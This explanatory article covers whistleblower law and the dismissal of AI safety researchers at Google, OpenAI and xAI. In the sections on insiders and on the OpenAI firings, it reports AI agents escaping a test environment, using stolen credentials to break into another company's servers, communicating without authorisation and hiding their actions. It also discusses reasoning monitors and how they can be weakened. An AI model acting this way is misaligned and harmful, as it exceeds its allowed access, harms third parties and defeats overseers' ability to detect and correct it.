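# Whistleblower protections and retaliation against AI researchers who raise concerns

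## What is whistleblowing, and why do AI companies depend on it?

Whistleblowing is when someone inside an organisation reports danger or wrongdoing there to someone able to act on the report. Accountants, engineers, nurses and civil servants have all done it, and many countries have laws that protect them from punishment when they do. Whistleblowing in artificial intelligence drew wide attention in 2024, when current and former staff of frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable AI models) signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about the technology. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities before anyone outside can use them, so their researchers are often the first to see a danger. But those researchers also rely on the company for their pay, shares and job references.

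A whistleblower is the insider who makes the report. The US labour department's guidance for employers, *Whistleblower protections*, applies the word to anyone who reports working conditions "that they believe to be unsafe or illegal", so it covers more than people who expose crimes. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish, and many honest and useful reports don't qualify.

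Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported, such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of pay or shares. According to *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, the test is whether the employer's action would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Such actions include blacklisting, which means interfering with a person's chances of another job, and subtler treatment such as ostracism or a false accusation of poor work. In OSHA's example, a worker tells her employer that she has called the agency about a fire hazard, and a few days later the employer refuses to let her swap a shift, though her colleagues may still swap theirs. The refusal is illegal if her call was the reason for it.

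An insider can report a concern to managers, government, an outside organisation or the press. Managers can fix a fault fastest, but they may be the people who decided to accept it. A government official may have the power to demand documents. In AI, the outside organisation might be an evaluator such as METR, which tests companies' models and examines their safety practices. It has the expertise to understand a technical warning but no power to order a company to act. A reporter can reach the public, but confidential information cannot be made secret again after it is published.

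Some writers reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports made outside the organisation. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide from a business-ethics organisation, makes that distinction and says that the great majority of employees tell someone inside. External reports are more common in famous cases. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the first reports went outside the organisation, and by the last report the share had passed 80%. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information). These figures don't show the odds facing an ordinary employee, because a case doesn't become famous when a manager listens and fixes the problem. The shift towards external reporting is better supported, because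 earlier research on less famous whistleblowers found it too.

Whom a whistleblower tells also matters legally. OSHA's general description of protected activities lists reports to the employer, government agencies and the police, but does not mention journalists or private organisations.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

Researchers who raise concerns need a special law to protect them because most American employment is at will, meaning a company may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason that is not illegal or for no reason. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), every US state except Montana presumes that a job is at will, while most other countries require an employer to have cause. In California, home to many of the leading AI companies, the Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) allows a job with no specified term to end "at the will of either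 party". Under that rule alone, a company could fire a researcher for warning about a model, openly give the warning as its reason, and owe her nothing.

Contracts and statutes can create exceptions to the rule, and a whistleblower law is one of them. It bars the employer from dismissing a worker for one particular reason, but doesn't give her a general right to keep her job. She therefore has to find a law that fits her case, and the employer, who may dismiss her for almost any other reason, can respond that it had a different one.

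Official summaries can make the exception sound wider than it is. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* simply lists retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" among the illegal grounds for dismissal. But according to NCSL, private-sector workers in states without a general whistleblower statute must rely on various federal and state laws on particular subjects. OSHA alone enforces more than 20 of these laws, covering airlines, nuclear plants, railways, food, securities and other fields, but AI development is not on its list. Courts in many states also recognise their own exception for dismissals that violate public policy, but most of those courts look for the policy in a constitution or a statute, so the exception is little help to someone whose concern no legislature has yet addressed.

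### The six elements of a protection law

Any law that protects whistleblowers has to settle six matters, and each of them involves a choice.

1. Whom the law covers: a legislature can protect employees alone or add contractors and others, which, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, may strengthen accountability but also obliges companies to build more reporting channels.
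2. What a worker may report: the law can protect only reports of lawbreaking, or also reports of dangers that no law yet forbids.
3. To whom: protection can stop at the company and the government, or reach outside organisations and the press, where trade secrets and security are harder to keep.
4. On what belief: the law can require the worker to be right, or only to have had good grounds.
5. How a worker proves retaliation: she may have to show that her report was the main reason for the punishment, or only that it played some part.
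6. What the worker gets: a successful claim can bring back the job and the lost wages, or a good deal more, up to a share of the penalty that the company pays.

A worker needs all of the first five, because generous compensation does not help a contractor if the law covers only employees, or an employee who told the wrong person. The fourth and fifth are the least obvious, and each has a standard legal solution.

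Whistleblower protections usually use a reasonable-belief standard, which protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong if a sensible person with the same facts would have believed the same thing. If an inspector found no fire hazard at the workplace in OSHA's example, the worker would generally still be protected for calling. OSHA requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief, based on what she knew when she called, that a violation had occurred or could occur. Without this standard, only people who were already certain could report safely, and certainty usually requires an investigation.

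Under most of these laws, a worker must reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. Some US protections for government workers and contractors also cover a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a single national programme to build human-level AI might be made safe, warns that this phrase fits AI badly, because experts disagree about the risks and nobody can predict when they will arise. One proposal it discusses would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would let a researcher report a danger of unknown size, but judges would have to decide what counts as a reasonable view on a question that divides experts.

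Many US whistleblower laws use the contributing-factor test. The worker has to show only that the report played some part in the punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have acted anyway. In one such case, Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, a few months after a very strong performance review. Murray attributes the dismissal to his complaints. UBS says he lost his job in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of positions, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025).

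Murray had to persuade the jury that, more likely than not, he had made a protected report, UBS knew about it, UBS took action against him at work, and the report contributed to his dismissal. UBS then had to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed him even if he had not made the report. The jury found for Murray. UBS objected that he had not proved it acted out of ill will towards him, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that he did not have to.

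The test favours the worker, as Congress intended. Older rules made a whistleblower show that the report was a "significant" or "predominant" reason for the employer's action, which is hard when the employer holds the emails and minutes and employs the witnesses. Congress adopted the looser standard for federal civil servants in 1989 and later extended it to industries where the public's safety or savings may depend on someone speaking up.

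Employers still have a real defence. UBS asked the U.S. Supreme Court to consider a case in which a whistleblower's report drives away a client, leaving the whistleblower with no work, and the company cuts the job. The Court said to change a single fact and see whether the outcome changes. The company wins if it would have cut the job had the client left for some other reason.

Courts disagree about how large a part the report must play in the employer's decision. The trial judge had told the jury that a factor contributes if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In February 2025 a divided panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found this too loose and threw out the verdict in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The majority reasoned that if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, the report has affected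 the decision but has not helped to cause it. Other federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have used the looser wording. The Supreme Court declined in November 2025 to take the case again, which left Murray without a verdict more than thirteen years after his dismissal.

### What only insiders can see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a product on sale without its maker's help, because users complain, academics run tests and journalists look into accidents. These sources are missing when a company uses a model only internally. Regulators therefore cannot reliably find out which systems a company is running, what the systems can do, whether staff follow the company's stated safety rules, or what worrying behaviour has turned up, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Developers increasingly rely on such models for AI research, according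 to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), and the models may perform privileged tasks such as producing training data and evaluating other models. A system that no outsider has examined may thus be helping to build or check the next one.

Test results and internal warnings are just as hard for outsiders to see. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about their models' risks and 31% for openness about what they were doing to reduce them. Those scores are two years old and may have changed. They measure what companies publish, so a company with a perfect score could still withhold a memo in which an engineer argued against a launch. An outside evaluator can learn some of what a company doesn't publish, within the limits of the access the company grants.

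At least 90% of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied were insiders. The two clear exceptions, Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, had evidence from outside the organisation. Markopolos worked out from a fund's reported returns that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and Brockovich helped to trace a town's illnesses to polluted water. Outsiders may have no such evidence about an unreleased AI model, which has no public record to analyse and may not have harmed anyone yet.

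AI companies have their own reasons to want staff to report problems. Their boards need these reports to learn of faults before customers do. Ethical Systems argues that when organisations punish people for speaking up internally, bad practices typically get worse until someone goes to a government agency or the press.

Little of what worries AI researchers is against the law, which also sets AI apart from older industries. An airline mechanic who finds a skipped inspection can usually point to the rule that required it. Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that an AI company could release a model without following its own safety policy, at clear risk to others, and perhaps break no law. Many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, so a researcher who reports a serious danger may not be protected.

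Suppose a researcher works in California for a frontier AI company, in an ordinary job with no fixed term. Three weeks before a new model launches, she tests its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. She runs them on computers cut off from the internet and the company's other machines, and finds that they can get out of this closed environment. She writes a memo describing the result and asks for a delay. The executive in charge of the launch reads it, decides that monitoring will catch any such behaviour after release, and overrules her. The executive may be right, and nobody has been hurt. The company seems to have departed from its own safety policy, but she cannot name a law it has broken.

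The researcher is invented, but her finding is plausible. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into other companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

She could keep raising the concern with her manager, write to a state official, tell an outside evaluator or call a reporter. Which of them could she tell without giving the company a lawful reason to fire her, and which could act within three weeks?

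## What has happened to AI researchers who criticised their employers?

AI researchers have taken concerns to managers, a board, outside researchers and the public. Eight of the people described below then lost their jobs. No employer has said that it dismissed any of them for raising a concern. Google and OpenAI gave other reasons, most often the mishandling of information, and the former employees give a different account.

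### Two ethics researchers at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with the linguist Emily Bender and several others, about the large language models that Google and its rivals were building. They warned that these models used a lot of energy, picked up prejudice from text collections too big to check, and produced fluent writing that readers could mistake for understanding.

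In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google authors' names. Gebru replied that unless Google told her who had objected and why, she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising Google's treatment of the paper and its record on diversity. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her message to the list were not what it expected of a manager.

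Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff she had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Gebru's message to the list and Dean's email both became public, so the order of events is fairly clear. People still disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave amounts to a resignation, and whether Google would have enforced the same rules against a paper it liked.

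More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that it had led some staff to question their place at the company, but he did not call it a dismissal.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked her out of her work account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

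Both accounts of Mitchell's dismissal could be true. Someone who wants to prove mistreatment needs documents, and collecting them may break a company rule. The employer can then cite a genuine violation, whatever its real reason for the dismissal.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021 and listed Gebru as an author, with Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It contained no allegation of illegal conduct, so it would not have counted as a protected disclosure under most whistleblower statutes.

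### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 the company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation. It accused both of leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

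Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview that June. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by thezvi that takes his side, summarises it. According to the summary, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and methods better against spies, especially Chinese ones. He shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him at length about his views on safety and security and about his team's loyalty.

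About the leak, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In the interview he said he had first removed anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

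OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of the security incident. The Information's report suggested that he may have lost his job because he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In that case, neither the memo nor the document would have been the main reason.

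Both sides agree that he sent a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it contained secrets, and the public can't tell who is right without seeing it. The warning over the memo would be better evidence of retaliation than the dismissal, because he says the company gave the memo as its reason for the warning. However, only his account of the warning is public.

### Devin Kim at xAI, and an executive at OpenAI

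Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 as an early hire and rose to a leadership post within months. He lost the job in September 2025 and sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026. The account below is his side of the case, as reported in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

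Kim says that he pressed for safeguards on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that Musk expected proper safety testing. Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards. According to Kim, Ba fired him abruptly, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge, and has not specified how much money he wants.

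Kim's lawyers took care to connect safety with the law. They wrote that he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A complaint only that Grok was dangerous might not have counted as a protected disclosure. The court may have to decide whether a prediction that the company will break the law qualifies as one.

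Kim's lawsuit could also produce evidence that the other disputes lack. If it goes forward, his lawyers can demand xAI's emails and question Ba under oath. A settlement could keep that evidence private.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

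This stated reason is unrelated to the launch or to confidential information, which makes the case hard to judge from outside. A company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously even when it concerns an internal critic, and it has good reason to keep the complaint private to protect a colleague who may have been wronged. That privacy would also protect a company that used a weak complaint to remove an inconvenient employee. No public evidence connects her dismissal to her opposition to the launch, though both are on record.

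### Korbak, Balesni and Wang at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety at the company. The dispute has since reached Congress.

The background to the dispute is a break-in that OpenAI revealed that July. A swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

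OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the hack. They had six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), and critics said OpenAI had given them too little time and access. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for these investigators, and Balesni worked on the company's own inquiry. In late August, METR published a detailed report showing how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. METR's report described the investigation as "brief", NPR reported.

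Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the letter she and her two colleagues later published, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, after the hack, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter that used the term and called for a slowdown.

Balesni also worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a person or another model can read those steps to catch plans to cheat or escape. This check works only while people can follow the steps and the steps reflect what the model is doing. A company that finds a more efficient way for its model to reason, with fewer readable steps, may therefore lose this safeguard as performance improves. If its rivals adopt the same method, the company will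 find it hard to go back.

For that reason Balesni wanted companies to commit jointly. He says he worked on such an agreement with OpenAI's executives and board, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that he too wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Two days after he said this, according to the piece, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor.

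### The leak investigation and the phones

On 1 September The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra and the security concerns it had raised. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal. The company was already on guard because, a few weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

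That September, OpenAI's security team reportedly called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The team found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026).

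Disappearing messages delete themselves after a time that the user sets. The setting is weak evidence of a leak, since plenty of people use it for ordinary privacy. It may also have destroyed the best evidence in the case. If the chats are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether the researchers gave away secrets.

OpenAI had invited Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, to study the hack, so some contact with OpenAI staff was legitimate. But permission to discuss the hack would not by itself have covered the design of a new model.

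Early reports were vaguer about what the company thought had leaked. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three deny having been The Information's source. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it either. It has described the information as mishandled only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the search for the source found that person or something else.

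### What each side says

On 8 October the three researchers each gave the reason that they say they heard from OpenAI.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that the company no longer trusted him. He said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. By his account, nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them, and nobody put anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

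Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them if it had specific concerns.

Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it never did. According to Koch and his co-authors, she says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

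OpenAI's statements are broader. When the news broke, it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote on X that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, without linking the dismissals to METR or the hack. It has not said publicly which rule each person broke.

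These accounts could both be true. In their letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", so he did share materials and judged for himself what was sensitive. If he sent an edited document to an outside researcher without asking for approval, he could truthfully say that he had leaked no secrets, and OpenAI could truthfully say that he had gone around its procedures. Aschenbrenner's dispute with the company two years earlier was similar.

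The accounts conflict on whether the outside contacts were authorised. The three wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders were "outside the mandates of our jobs". Korbak's position is the strongest, because OpenAI had assigned him to work with the people he says it dismissed him for talking to. He could still have told them too much, but OpenAI would need to identify something he was not supposed to share.

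Both sides in Wang's case seem to agree that she opened the email. The important question is whether OpenAI usually dismisses employees for that, particularly when its own IT department had left the access open and the employee admitted it.

### The letter and the reaction to it

The three researchers sent their four-page letter of 8 October to three OpenAI bodies that advise on or oversee safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Much of the letter is about policy. The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with those elsewhere.

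They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. The company denied any such plan. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

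That fear has not come true so far. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company within an agreed scope. They may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreement counts against the idea that OpenAI dismissed the three to shut METR out, but it doesn't rule out a narrower motive, such as wanting contact with evaluators to go through channels the company controls.

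The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, and who cannot find out what the colleague did wrong, cannot know which conversations are safe. The cautious response is to have fewer of them. Outsiders can hardly measure this effect, because they cannot count what people decide not to say.

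People outside the company reacted before many facts were available. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, immediately wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he had no firm opinion because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He doubted that the law protected disclosures to private safety organisations, but added that this did not make the dismissals right. Koch and his co-authors sided with the researchers, noting that two days before the dismissals OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

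On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, Constantin reported.

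Answers to these questions would do much to settle the dispute. But a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, and a company may decline to answer or answer only in part. The lawmakers say OpenAI has already given them one incomplete answer. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI once that summer, and the company left these warnings out of the answer it sent him on 31 August.

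The two employees' warnings show the value of insiders more clearly than the dismissals do. If the report is right, staff identified the weakness before it caused harm and told the people who could fix it, but failed to persuade them. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the hack against its new monitoring system, and that the system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than a live test because the designers know what went wrong, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company useful warning.

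### Those who resigned and then spoke

Other researchers left by choice and criticised their employers afterwards. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack was part of his reason for leaving, and that his resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

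OpenAI had been through a wave of departures before. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and later challenged the company's exit contracts, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned that May, as Fortune (2024) and other outlets reported. In early 2026 another OpenAI researcher left over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, explaining in a New York Times essay that she feared it could be used to manipulate people.

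People who resign first avoid some of the harm of dismissal. They can choose when to leave and prepare what to say, and the company has not dismissed them for a breach of trust. Readers can judge Robinson's criticism without first working out whether he mishandled a document. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had to defend their conduct before they could get their views on monitoring heard.

But a researcher who resigns gives up her salary and any shares she has not yet earned. She can no longer see new test results or argue against a launch from inside, and her replacement may be less worried. She also gives up most of her legal position, because a retaliation claim usually requires the employer to have acted against her. She can still claim that the company forced her out, but she has to show that conditions had become intolerable.

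Resignation is also evidence that critics are sincere, since people rarely give up well-paid work for a view they do not hold, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon and Robinson may have seen more than the public has, but a listener who cannot see the same documents has to decide how far to trust their judgement.

### Why the motive is hard to establish

In most of these cases, the researcher criticised the company and was dismissed soon afterwards. That timing is a reason for suspicion, but people who work on safety raise concerns regularly. If a researcher who complains every month is dismissed, the dismissal will come within a month of a complaint, whatever the reason for it.

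Any dismissal at OpenAI on 1 October 2026 would have closely followed a notable event, because the preceding three months had brought the Hugging Face hack, the staff letter on pacing, METR's report, the Astra launch and the White House accord. The timing is equally consistent with an attempt to silence critics and with a month-long search for the source of the 1 September press report on the company's secret technique.

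The timing of a dismissal is stronger evidence of retaliation when it is specific and the employer had not previously complained about the employee. Kim says in his lawsuit that he lost his job just before a safety presentation, which would be a striking coincidence, but xAI may have a different account of the preceding weeks. Trevor Murray, the UBS analyst, could point to a very strong review a few months before his dismissal. Any similar records for the AI researchers are mostly in company files.

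Employers' stated reasons are no easier to check. OpenAI has published none of the evidence from its investigation. It may have good reasons, since the evidence might contain the secrets it wants to protect, and lawyers advise companies to say little about people who might sue. Balesni's invitation to write to the three privately weakens this defence somewhat, because OpenAI could give them details without publishing them. The researchers are reporting conversations that the public has no record of, and they too have a reputation to protect.

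Google and OpenAI cited the handling of information in five of the eight dismissals: Mitchell's, Aschenbrenner's and the three in October. Such a charge would make a convenient pretext, because confidentiality rules are broad, most employees probably bend them at some point, and the company can refuse to give details by calling them confidential. The pattern could also be innocent, since people who think their employer is doing something dangerous collect documents and consult outside experts, which makes them more likely than their colleagues to break those rules.

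A company can also have both motives at once. It may dismiss a critic for a real violation when it would have let a less troublesome employee off with a warning. To test for this, one would compare the critic with people who broke the same rule and had not criticised anyone. At OpenAI, that would mean finding out how many employees had opened an email by mistake and what happened to them, and whether colleagues outside the safety teams discussed their work on Signal and kept their jobs. Gebru's colleagues made this kind of argument when they said that Google routinely approved papers at short notice. Such comparisons are better evidence than timing, but only the employer has the full data. Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed alongside Aschenbrenner, is a weak comparison. He is not known to have criticised the company, but he too had spent time on its safety team, and nobody outside OpenAI knows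 whether the two did the same thing.

The known cases also don't show how often AI companies punish criticism, because they are a selected sample, like the famous whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied. Some critics stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and was working there in September 2026 when he gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%. More than a thousand people signed the July letter on pacing. A researcher could measure the risk of speaking up by following all the signatories for a few years and comparing their dismissals and promotions with those of similar colleagues who did not sign.

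The known cases could also understate the problem. Gebru went on to found a research institute, Mitchell took a job at Hugging Face, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, and Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety. People with such prospects can risk a public fight. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her job may accept a quiet exit or an unwanted transfer and never appear in the press. Others may have signed contracts that forbid them to describe what happened.

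## How have contracts and company policies kept AI staff quiet?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. Such an agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the critic relies only on public facts. Technology companies commonly use a narrower contract, the confidentiality agreement, which forbids someone to reveal private information. A former researcher who has signed only a confidentiality agreement may write that her old employer releases its models too quickly, provided she keeps its secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid this criticism.

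### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract governing the units, a quarter of them normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Vested equity is equity an employee has already earned, and start-up staff generally assume nobody can take it back.

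Under an exception in the same contract, an employee who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims" in a form acceptable to the company, or she lost all her units, including the vested ones. A general release usually means a promise not to sue, so even a careful reader of the contract might not have expected to give up the right to criticise the company.

In 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a letter stating the 60-day rule and a release that became void unless they signed it within seven days, so they had that long to find a lawyer and decide. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", according to emails that Vox described on 22 May 2024.

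An employee who signed gave up almost any legal claim against OpenAI, including claims of retaliation, as far as the law allowed. She promised, with no end date, not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. She also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, her tax adviser and her immediate family. If she broke these promises, OpenAI could take back her equity and recover its legal costs. In exchange, she kept her vested units but received nothing new.

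The release had an exception that let her give information to a government agency, but none for criticism voiced to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

The secrecy term also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed the agreement. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), the first report on the terms, states that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach of it.

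OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees without cancelling their units. Units in a private company aren't traded on a stock exchange, so their owners usually wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises. The 2023 contract let OpenAI choose who could take part. One former employee refused to sign the first release and consulted a lawyer. Vox reported that OpenAI then sent him new papers, which no longer threatened to cancel his units but barred him from future sales unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might have been unable to sell them.

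### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he had about $2 million in equity at stake, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

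If he had signed, he would have kept the equity, but he could have lost all of it by explaining publicly why he had left. He refused, expecting to lose the money. He was then free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

OpenAI later said that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. Under that promise, Kokotajlo would lose no vested units, but he could not have known this when he refused to sign. According to Vox, most former employees gave in to the pressure. Refusing would have been much harder for a colleague with debts or a less secure career.

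### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

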